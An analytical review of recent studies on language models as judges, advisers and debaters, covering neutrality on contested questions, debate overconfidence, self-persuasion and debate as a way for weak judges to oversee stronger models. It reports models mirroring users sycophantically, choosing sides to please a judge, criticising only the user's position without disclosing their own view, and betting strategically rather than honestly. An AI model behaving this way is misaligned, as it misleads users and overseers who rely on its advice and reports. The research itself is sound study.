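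### Whether a tie means the same as "debatable"

The pairwise prompt tells the model to choose the better answer rather than the right side, so the model can choose an essay without agreeing with it. Radharapu and colleagues print an example from GPT-4o. Asked whether people should become vegetarian, the model replied that it was a personal decision with good arguments on both sides. As a pairwise judge, it chose the "yes" essay in all three runs, twice for its coverage and its references to the American Dietetic Association and the United Nations, and once for addressing the question more directly. As a pointwise judge, it gave "yes" an 8 and "no" a 7, which counts as taking a side, but it criticised both essays for leaving out the opposing case. That criticism is consistent with still treating the question as open.

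Under the debate prompt, the judge instead decides which answer is most likely to be correct, or whether the evidence supports a tie. Every model declared more ties under this prompt than as a pairwise judge, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 0.4% to 62%. The debate judge also had far more text to read, so the wording of the question may not be the only cause. Position bias may also contribute to the difference, since the same Llama model strongly preferred one position in the test by Usami and colleagues. Swapping the essays in half the cases balances that preference across the two sides, but each of those verdicts still counts as choosing a side rather than a tie.

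Two further tests on GPT-4o help separate these explanations. In one, Radharapu and colleagues asked the questions without offering a neutral reply and had GPT-4o classify the free-form answers. In the other, the judge compared bare answers such as "yes" and "no" instead of essays. The table compares the neutrality rates from these tests with the main ones, in percent, for the nine datasets that have all five figures.

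| Questions | Free answer | Answer with neutral option | Judge of bare answers | Judge of essays | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 89 | 97 | 99 | 22 | 63 |
| Political controversies | 78 | 94 | 98 | 18 | 28 |
| General etiquette | 49 | 78 | 97 | 2 | 51 |
| Conflicting web evidence | 31 | 85 | 77 | 3 | 35 |
| Unsolved questions | 31 | 80 | 84 | 2 | 27 |
| Moral dilemmas | 30 | 84 | 96 | 39 | 30 |
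| Reddit posts | 21 | 73 | 99 | 11 | 21 |
| Story-linking | 8 | 26 | 7 | 2 | 20 |
| Causal stories | 3 | 22 | 32 | 2 | 13 |

With no essays to compare, the pairwise judge was about as neutral as the answerer. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to brevity, since the judge gave one-word answers very low scores and so found them equally poor. But brevity alone should have produced ties on every set, and the judge usually preferred one bare answer on story-linking and causal stories, the two sets on which GPT-4o usually took a side when answering. The comparison covers only one model and isn't exact, because these tests also tried simpler judge prompts. Still, it suggests that the essays caused most of the fall in neutrality and that comparing two answers did not cause it by itself.

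When GPT-4o answers in free text, without a neutral option, its average neutrality drops from 71% to 38%, not far above the 32% it reached as a judge of debates. On questions outside taste and politics, it was slightly more neutral as a debate judge than in free text (28% against 25%). Free-text figures are also uncertain, because someone has to decide how much hedging makes an answer neutral. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), human and model classifiers hardly ever disagreed about which side a committed answer took, even in a sample selected for difficult cases, but they did disagree about whether an answer was committed.

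Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly found that how consistent a model looks across two tasks can depend on which replies each task permits. They ranked the preferences of 24 models among 16 values twice, once from choices between pairs of values in the abstract and once from choices of action in 3,000 dilemmas. When both prompts forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract comparison also allowed "equal preference" or "depends" and the analysis dropped those replies. When the dilemmas allowed neutral replies too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained.

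The practical part of Radharapu and colleagues' conclusion still holds. A model that calls contested questions debatable will not reliably produce ties when it grades essays on them. A developer who uses pairwise verdicts as rewards will get a winner almost every time, and the trained model may learn to favour whichever side's essays the judge found better written.

The study doesn't show that judging brings out an opinion the model withheld when answering. Testing that would require giving the model both essays and then asking again whether the answer is yes, no or debatable. The claim that debate reduces neutrality is well supported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which became less neutral on all ten datasets. For GPT-4o, the result depends on how one asks the plain question, and for Llama 3.1 8B, average neutrality fell by only seven points.

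### What a model picks and what it advises

A more recent study, *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026), separates the quality of an essay from the side it takes. It put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each question came with two opposing positions.

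The experimenters first found which side each model picks by asking it six times, "If you had to come down on one side, which would it be?" Then, in fresh conversations, they either asked the model to argue for a stated side or played a user who leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through. In one version of this request for help, the user had only been asked the question, and in another, the user had to make the decision. Two other models scored how strongly each reply supported one side, from −4 to +4, and were told to ignore how well it argued.

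Suppose a positive score means that the reply supports the model's own pick. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards that pick and s₂ the score when the user leans against it. Then:

- Own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2
- Ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

If a model scores +4 with a user who shares its pick and −2 with a user who doesn't, its own influence is 1 and its ask influence is 3. Its advice mostly follows the user's pick but leans moderately towards its own.

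When the prompt told the models to argue for a side, ask influence averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4, and own influence was close to zero. An assigned argument thus gave almost no clue to what the model would pick. The results for users who wanted help with a policy question they had been asked were much more varied:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
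| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Grok 4.6 opened every reply on cancelling student debt with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra largely supported the user's position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually reached no verdict, but when a neutral reply was not an option, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. When the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by about half a point on average across all subjects, while own influence stayed about the same.

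Work by Mahajan and colleagues suggests that a model's forced pick might be an artefact of making it choose. Pradhan and colleagues have some evidence against this for the three models whose internal activity they could examine. They trained a simple classifier on that activity to detect whether the user's lean matched the model's pick. On policy questions, the classifier was right 88% of the time for Ministral, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost completely. Pushing the activity toward the opposite side reversed the advice of Ministral and Qwen, but barely changed the arguments all three models were assigned to make. The classifier may have picked up something broader than agreement, such as a general assistant manner, and the experiment doesn't show whether the closed models would behave the same way.

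The model's pick also affected which faults a reply pointed out. When users leaned against the pick, 46% of replies criticised only the user's side, compared with 16% when users leaned towards it. Of the replies that criticised only the user's side, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view of its own.

Some of this pull comes from questions that aren't purely matters of opinion. Own influence was more than four times as large on moral questions as on policy questions for every model, but one of the moral questions is whether an executive should secretly read a competitor's confidential information. Advice against that may owe more to the law than to the model's preferences. Similarly, one of the social convention questions is whether to stand in the aisle as soon as the plane has landed, while the seatbelt sign is still on. This objection applies less to the policy questions, where own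 influence was small for every model except Grok. Pradhan and colleagues used only one English template for each kind of request and didn't check the scores against human ratings.

### Consistency across roles in other recent models

Other studies from 2026 compare two roles at a time. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. A model playing the user either pressed for an opinion over five turns or argued a side without asking for one. An assistant mirrored the user if it ended up agreeing with a user who supported a claim and, in another conversation, with a user who opposed it. The median assistant did so on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. The figure rose from 21% to 87% for Gemini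 3.1 Pro but only from 5% to 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it fell from 32% to 24% for Kimi K2.

Each of those conversations contained one side's arguments, so it is reasonable for an assistant to move somewhat towards that side. This is harder to defend on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where some assistants also gave way. A low score on Nogueira and colleagues' measure of inconsistency can mean that an assistant mirrors the user consistently. The assistants' overall pattern of behaviour differed between asking and arguing on 24% to 74% of topics, and Mistral Large 3, which had the lowest figure, mirrored the user on most topics either way.

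Chen, Chen and Li (2026) change the role more cleanly in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, each with one reply. The model either played the poster and judged whether the reply had changed its view, or judged as an outsider whether the reply would have changed the poster's view. The post, the reply and the permitted verdicts were the same in both roles. All eight models found replies less persuasive when judging as outsiders. The two tasks still differ slightly, because the outsider has to predict how stubborn someone else would be.

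Even a model that applies the same standard in both roles may not be a good judge. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, by having each produce something to a specification and then check whether it met the specification. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the two steps, models averaged 0.89 when giving a valid example of a concept and 0.58 when writing a right answer with a faulty explanation. On the latter task, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05. The more consistent models also repeated more of the medical errors that doctors had identified in a separate set of cases.

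## What arguing an assigned side does to the debater's own estimates

The experiment by Pradhan and colleagues showed that a debater's speech is poor evidence of its own view. But an experimenter can also ask the debater to estimate its chance of winning, or to give its own answer to the question after the debate.

### Private bets on winning

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions. The models included o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. One motion would stop any shareholder from holding more than 15% of the votes in a large social media company, and another would have governments regulate space activities rather than run them. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could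 see the other's speech from that round. After each speech, a debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a private note.

The experiment had four conditions of 60 debates each. The table shows the average bet after each speech, in percent, and the share of debates in which both sides finished above 75%.

| Opponent and information | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both above 75% |
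|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| A copy, described as equally able | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0 |
| A copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0 |
| A copy, with both debaters' bets made public | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3 |

Debaters were overconfident from the start and became more so, even as they read their opponents' arguments. In all 60 debates between different models, both sides finished with confidence above 50%.

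### Finding the error without a referee

These bets contain an error whoever deserved to win. Suppose one debater puts its chance of winning at p and its opponent puts its own chance at q. One of them wins and the other loses, so their average result is always ½. Their average bet exceeds that by

(p + q)/2 − ½ = (p + q − 1)/2.

Debaters facing a different model placed an average closing bet of 83.3% on winning, which overestimated their average chance of 50% by 33.3 points. The calculation doesn't use the debates' outcomes, so no verdict could change that figure.

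A single pair of high bets is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because debaters who have read only their own opening speech can both reasonably expect to win. Over many debates, though, well-calibrated debaters would win 73% of the debates in which they bet 73%, and the two sides can't both win 73% of the time. Lack of information is also a weak explanation for high bets by the closing round, when each debater has read everything except its opponent's last speech.

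The rise in confidence is a separate error. A well-calibrated debater may become more or less confident as the debate goes on, but an argument that improves one side's chances reduces the other's, so the average over both sides should stay at 50%. In debates between different models, the average rose by 10.3 points. Nine of the ten models became more confident, including Gemma 3 27B, which went from 67.5% to 88.3%. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 65.4% to 64.0%.

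To find out who had won, Prasad and Nguyen gave each of the 60 debates between different models to six AI judges (three models, two runs of each). The judges were unanimous on only 23. The panel awarded about 70% of the debates to the opposition, although the motions were meant to be balanced. The researchers therefore leave the verdicts out of their main findings.

If the opposition really had an advantage, an opposition debater would have been right to bet above 50% even against a copy of itself, and the chance of exactly 50% stated in the prompt would have been wrong. One opposition debater did note that its side of the motion seemed slightly stronger. But if the advantage was real, debaters on the other side should have bet well below 50%, and the average over both sides would still have been 50%.

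The effect of stating the odds is less clear than it looks in the table. The opening average of 50.0% combines models that bet too high with models that bet too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 36% to 54%, and Qwen-Max from 43% to 62%. These two models account for half of the overall rise of 7.1 points, and part of their rise corrected an underestimate. The other eight rose from about 53% to 57% on average, and one of them, o3-mini, started and finished at 50%.

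Prasad and Nguyen say the even odds were only implied in the public condition, but the prompt they print for it explicitly gives the chance of winning as exactly 50%. If the debaters received that prompt, their opening bets were still 63.5% in public, even though the same statement of the odds brought them down to 50% in private. Opening bets were also puzzlingly low in a smaller run with four rounds and five of the models. They averaged 49.7%, although the same five models had opened at about 73% against different opponents in the three-round debates. Confidence still rose to 58.6% in the longer debates, so the rise looks more dependable than the starting level.

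### What the bets measured

A bet is a good measure of confidence only if the rules reward an honest one. In this experiment each debater had 100 tokens. The winner received its own bet and its opponent's, and the loser forfeited its bet. Let b be a debater's bet, o its opponent's bet and p its chance of winning. If the winner gains both amounts, the expected gain is

p(b + o) − (1 − p)b = po + (2p − 1)b.

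The expected gain grows with b whenever p is above ½, so a debater with a 55% chance of winning should bet all 100 tokens. If receiving one's own bet only means getting it back, the expected gain is po − (1 − p)b, and the best bet is zero. Betting its true estimate is not a debater's best strategy under either reading.

Some debaters did bet strategically, though this seems to have been uncommon. One argued that its opponent, being a copy, would bet high, so it should bet the maximum to collect the largest payout. Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the bets with the private notes, and it classed 3.1% of the bets against different models as higher than the confidence in the note. The figure was 11.6% in private debates between copies that were told only that they were equally capable. The check is rough because fewer than half of the notes in most conditions gave a number, and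 Gemini had to infer the rest from the wording. Still, it suggests that the debaters' reasoning was about as overconfident as their bets.

It is less clear whether arguing a side caused the overconfidence. Chat models overstate their confidence on ordinary questions too, and Prasad and Nguyen cite evidence that training on human preferences makes them give more ratings of 7 out of 10. A model that tends to answer "about 70%" would start near 73% even if arguing had not changed its estimate. This tendency explains the later rise in confidence less easily, though a model might also report more confidence simply because the conversation has become longer.

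A useful control would give the same transcripts to a copy of the model that isn't debating and ask it, in separate conversations, for each side's chance of winning. If its two estimates added up to about 100% while the debaters' added up to 167%, the debating role would be the likely cause of the overconfidence. Without that control, the experiment shows that models are overconfident while debating, but not that debating is the cause. Either way, a debater's own estimate is useless as a guide to who is winning.

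Confidence rose much less when the prompt told debaters to think through why they would win, but also to consider explicitly why the opponent could win. In debates between copies, it rose by 3.1 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11.1 points under the ordinary prompt. The debaters still finished 20 points above the correct figure of 50%. Telling debaters that their opponent was highly skilled, when it was actually a copy, helped less. They started at 63.9%, almost the same as debaters who expected an equal, and rose by 6.7 points to 70.6%.

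Human debaters also overestimate their chances. In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007), US college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, close to the 64.1% at which models opened against copies of themselves. The human estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening bets against different opponents. Prasad and Nguyen infer that people adjust their estimates to the situation more than models do. That may be right, but a wide spread shows only that the estimates differed. Showing that they were more accurate would require comparing them with the debate results.

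### Whether a debater comes to believe its side

Expecting to win is different from believing that one's side is right. A barrister may expect to win a case without believing the client, and a debater convinced of its side may expect to lose before a hostile judge. To test for self-persuasion, an experimenter has to ask debaters about the subject of the debate rather than its outcome, and assign sides at random, because people who choose their side tend to agree with it already.

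Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign experienced debaters to a side at random. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue and became more confident in that side's position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side did not remove it.

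The equivalent test for a language model must also keep the debater's speech, or some record of it, in the prompt when the model is asked for its later estimate. A person remembers having argued, but a model used in the ordinary way keeps only what is in its prompt. Asked the same question in a new conversation, it would answer as it did before the debate. Any after-effect of advocacy therefore comes from the accumulated text, and it matters most for assistants that work through long sessions or store notes between them.

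Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how such text changes a model's answers. They asked each model a question, let it discuss the question for ten rounds with another company's model that had given the opposite answer, and then asked again. Half of the 60 questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let artists hold a loud street performance when their sound permit is delayed by a backlog. The other half were requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. The prompt told each debater that its opponent started from the opposing view and invited it to argue for its own.

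The table shows how often the models changed their choices after a debate, and how far they moved towards the opposing view on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows how often the models changed the action they would take, as classified by another model. The last column comes from a separate experiment on political questions, in which the models read long texts instead of debating.

| Model | Choice changed after debate | Points moved towards the other view | Action changed after debate | Choice changed after reading |
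|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 | 40.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 | 17.8% | 6.7% |

These debaters were defending the view they had started with, but on average they moved towards the opponent's. Self-persuasion would have made them firmer, so the opponent's arguments outweighed any effect it had. The result doesn't rule out self-persuasion, since a model that had only listened might have moved further.

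Geng and colleagues also ran one-sided conversations, in which one model tried to change another's mind with a particular technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. GPT-5 changed its choice in 61% to 73% of these conversations, depending on the technique, compared with 55% after a two-sided debate. Arguing its own side in the debate may have made GPT-5 a little less likely to change its choice. The other models showed no such pattern, and DeepSeek V3.1 changed its choice slightly more often after a debate than after any of the one-sided techniques.

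Several things other than persuasion could inflate the figures. The percentages count every changed answer, including any that would have changed if the experimenters had just repeated the question. Selecting questions on which two models disagree makes this worse, because an unusual answer is more likely to create a disagreement and less likely to recur. Some of the changes may also have been sensible responses to new information, even if they made the answers less predictable. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the doubtful requests, and Geng and colleagues suggest that its refusals persuaded other models that the requests might be harmful.

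The reading experiment is informative because nobody was trying to persuade the model. It read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, was asked only to summarise them, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4, which did not take part in the debates, changed its choice on 27.2% of the questions. Stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the text. Removing the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question did not consistently reduce the shift. The general outlook of a long text may therefore matter more than its specific claims, although similarity in meaning is a crude way to find the sentences that make an argument.

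### Disagreeing without changing position

Newer models held their positions much more firmly in a study of debate without a judge. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, formed groups of two or three from five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The groups discussed 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each member first chose an answer and wrote a paragraph supporting it. The members then replied to one another over four or five turns. With each reply, they privately recorded how much they agreed with the message they were answering and which option they now preferred.

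The instructions for each turn were friendly, neutral or hostile. Friendly instructions asked the member to look for common ground, and hostile ones told it to test every position and not to agree without a substantive reason. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies to friendly instructions, depending on the group, but in only 10% to 19% of replies to hostile ones. A model from a different family judged that the text of the replies mostly matched these reports. Yet Qian found that members chose the same option in their first and last answers in 92% to 97% of cases.

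So an instruction to disagree can change most of what a model says in a discussion without changing its answer. The answers may have been stable partly because of the questions. Even without instructions about tone, members strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received, which suggests that many discussions gave them little reason to reconsider. A message can also challenge a member's reasons without challenging its conclusion. In one exchange, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both rejected the statement about boys and university. Terra objected that university doesn't suit everyone and isn't a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both points and rewrote its paragraph but kept its answer.

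For Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, Qian could see the probability the model gave each option. Before the discussion, when the prompt contained only the question, Qwen gave an average of 45.9% to the option it went on to choose. Once the prompt also contained its own answer and its discussion so far, that average rose to 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. After that, the probabilities hardly changed, even when another member objected.

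That jump resembles commitment, in which a model that has stated an answer becomes very likely to repeat it. It could also reflect the reasons in the model's opening paragraph, which the earlier prompt did not include. Either way, what a model has already written seems to strongly influence its next answer, so a speech for an assigned side could plausibly do the same. But the members here had chosen their own answers, and a prompt that says "you were told to argue this" might weaken the effect.

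Qwen's support for its reasons was less stable than its choice of option. The model rated its earlier paragraph on a scale of 1 to 7, once after reading another member's argument and once after reading neutral filler of about the same length. In exchanges where both members leaned towards disagreement, its average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's rating hardly changed. Recording only the final option would not have revealed this difference between the two models.

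Qian also ran a version in which one member was privately ordered to oppose the message it was answering. The member it opposed replied with qualified disagreement 76% of the time, up from 26% in the original discussions, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4%. These figures show how models respond to forced opposition. The member that received the orders is more relevant to self-persuasion, but the published results do not cover what it chose afterwards.

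GPT-5 changed its choice after more than half of its debates, while members running GPT-5.6 rarely changed theirs. This doesn't establish that models became harder to sway, because the two experiments differ in most other ways. Geng and colleagues selected questions on which the debaters disagreed, let them argue for ten rounds and asked the question again afterwards. Qian did not select for disagreement, used shorter discussions and had members record their choice while writing a reply. Running GPT-5.6 on the questions GPT-5 debated would show whether the newer model is harder to sway.

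### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In the experiments described so far, models defended their own answer or discussed it freely. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares how models argue for positions they hold and positions they don't. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To find each model's prior stance, the researchers asked it 300 subjective questions five times each, requiring a clear position, and then asked again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent.

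Before a debate, a model could choose which side to defend. Some prompts described the judge as someone likely to reject the model's prior stance. In one case the model had put doing one's duty above personal retribution, so the prompt described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The difference was far larger than chance would produce, both in debates and in consultancies, where the model had no opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancies, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debates.

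Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the prompt told the models to convince the judge and win. Choosing the side that the judge already prefers is a sensible way to do that, and a human debater with the same goal might do the same. The term fits better for a product that has to keep its users satisfied, where the incentive is similar but nobody has told the model that it is playing a game. In either case, the side a debater chooses is no more reliable as evidence of its view than a side it is assigned.

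The judge that decided the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and was told to be objective. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of the time. Overall, o3 was the most persuasive debater at 111, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the least at −88. The researchers rated each model separately for the sides it agreed with and the sides it didn't, and all four were more persuasive on the sides they agreed with. Consultants also won more often when defending their prior stance.

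The researchers take this as support for the central claim behind debate, that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. They count a debater as lying whenever it argues for something it believes is false, even if the claim is true. A simpler explanation is that the side the debater believes wins because the judge already believes it too. In one of the moral scenarios, the question is whether a judge should accept a bribe, and in another, whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. Nearly any model will answer no to both, whether it is debating or judging the debate.

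There is good evidence that the side mattered more than the debater. On a given question, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, even though different models argued for that side in different debates. Discarding every question on which a model wavered probably strengthened this effect, because the remaining questions have the most settled answers. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it does not make the two sides equally easy to defend. A better test would use questions on which two models hold opposite stances and have both argue for the same side. If the model that agreed with that side won more often, after allowing for its general skill, belief would be the more likely cause.

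Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own stance and one against it, without telling GPT-5 which was which. GPT-5 more often preferred the argument against the model's stance for clarity, relevance and use of evidence, though arguments for the model's stance were slightly less combative. A debater with the weaker case thus seems to have written better arguments and still lost, as one would expect if the judge usually favoured the other side from the start.

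Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt that this applies to models. The need for evidence may be enough to explain the more elaborate arguments. Someone who defends a particular bribe has to give reasons, because they can't rely on the reader's agreement as an opponent of bribery can.

### Which facts a role brings in

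Advocates influence readers through their choice of facts as well as their arguments, and a role can affect that choice even when the task is only to summarise. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal cases and half private disputes. The models summarised each criminal case as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence lawyer and with no role. In private disputes, lawyers for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

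In a preliminary check on o1, another model compared each summary with one that legal experts had published on a Swiss law blog. It looked for missing legal points and gave a bias score from 0 to 10. Summaries written as a judge averaged 6.5. The prosecutor's scored 0.15 higher, the defence lawyer's 0.48 higher, and those of the lawyers in private disputes 0.50 and 0.57 higher. These differences are reliable but small, and the judge's summaries score so high that the scale can't be measuring partisanship alone. A summary may omit a point that the blog included simply because it prioritises other points.

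Length doesn't explain why the lawyers' summaries left out more points. In criminal cases, o1 wrote an average of 670 words as a defence lawyer and 380 as a judge, so the defence summaries had more room for the missing points.

The main analysis counted facts directly. A model extracted the relevant facts from each decision, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checked which of them appeared in each summary. The measure of slant is

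share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included.

A summary that includes 80% of the facts that help the defendant and 50% of those that hurt the defendant would score 0.3. Cho and colleagues found that the lawyers' summaries were more selective about facts than summaries written from neutral roles, and that summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when the prompt asked for some balance.

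They call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reaching the conclusion one wants. For the lawyers, the prompts offer a simpler explanation. The judge's prompt asked for an impartial summary of the facts and the legal arguments. The defence lawyer's prompt asked for arguments that support the client, then the facts behind them, then replies to likely objections. A model that followed these instructions would select favourable facts even if the role itself had no influence. Prosecutors also take a side in court, but Swiss law requires them to consider evidence in the defendant's favour, and their prompt included this requirement. The prosecutor's summaries scored almost the same as the judge's, which suggests that the detailed instructions mattered more than the job title. An experiment could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the role by asking every role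 only to summarise the decision.

Whether the slant came from the title or the instructions makes little difference to someone who reads only the summary. A lawyer who requests a defence summary expects it to favour the defence. A colleague who later finds the same text in a case file may take it for a neutral account, and so may a model that receives it as background for another task. A debater's opponent can supply facts the debater left out, but a summary has no opponent, and its text doesn't show that anything is missing.

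## What a judge takes from a finished debate transcript

Unlike a one-sided summary, a debate transcript includes the opposing side's arguments. Only the judge reads the whole transcript, including the closing speeches, which neither debater could answer. The judge has no side to defend, though it may already have a view on the question. It also reads the speeches in a fixed order, so one of two simultaneous speeches always comes first.

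A judge may change its verdict after a debate because the transcript contains new evidence, such as an input on which a program fails. But reading a page of confident advocacy may also make the judge more willing to accept any answer, and the judge may give a speech extra weight because of where it appears in the transcript.

### Early experiments and hidden information

Khan and colleagues let only the debaters read the story, and the judge started near chance and became more accurate after a debate. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by having them argue against copies of themselves, and the judge's accuracy rose.

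Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there, and debate did little better than asking the judge directly. It sometimes did worse, when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

Arguments can sway a judge even when there is no hidden information to reveal. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, both old models, as judges of claims about Covid and the climate. Both became more accurate when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Debate improved their accuracy by a smaller amount, but their verdicts were steadier.

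### Adding a critic to an answer

Elasky and colleagues studied whether a weak judge that sees the whole problem can tell if a stronger model's answer is right. They compared five formats. In direct answering, the judge model solves the problem itself. In opening-only consultancy, it sees the problem and an answer from a stronger model, the proposer. Full consultancy adds two rounds in which the proposer defends its answer. Opening-only debate replaces those rounds with a critic's opening, which agrees or disagrees with the answer and gives reasons. Full debate follows the critic's opening with two rounds of speeches by both sides.

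The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check the programs, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require the solver to infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update, added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The judges were well behind the debaters on the puzzles, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% alone and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. On the programming problems, the gaps were only 9 to 13 percentage points.

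Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge that accepted everything would look accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Let A be the number of right answers the judge accepts, R the number of wrong answers it rejects, and E the number of its errors of both kinds. Then:

macro-F1 = A / (2A + E) + R / (2R + E)

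A perfect judge has a macro-F1 of 1. If 61% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 0.38. The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
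| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate reliably beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both puzzle rows, the first code row and the first two maths rows. The gain in plain accuracy was about 11 points on the puzzles, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on maths. The other three rows showed no reliable difference.

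Consultancy is a weak baseline in mathematics, though, because in all three maths rows the judge scored 7 to 11 points lower with the proposer's defence of its answer than with the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after a debate and 75.0 with no speeches, so for that pair debate was better than consultancy but no better than the answer alone. Debate's clear gains over the answer alone are on the puzzles (15 to 19 points) and on code with the larger Qwen pair (17 points).

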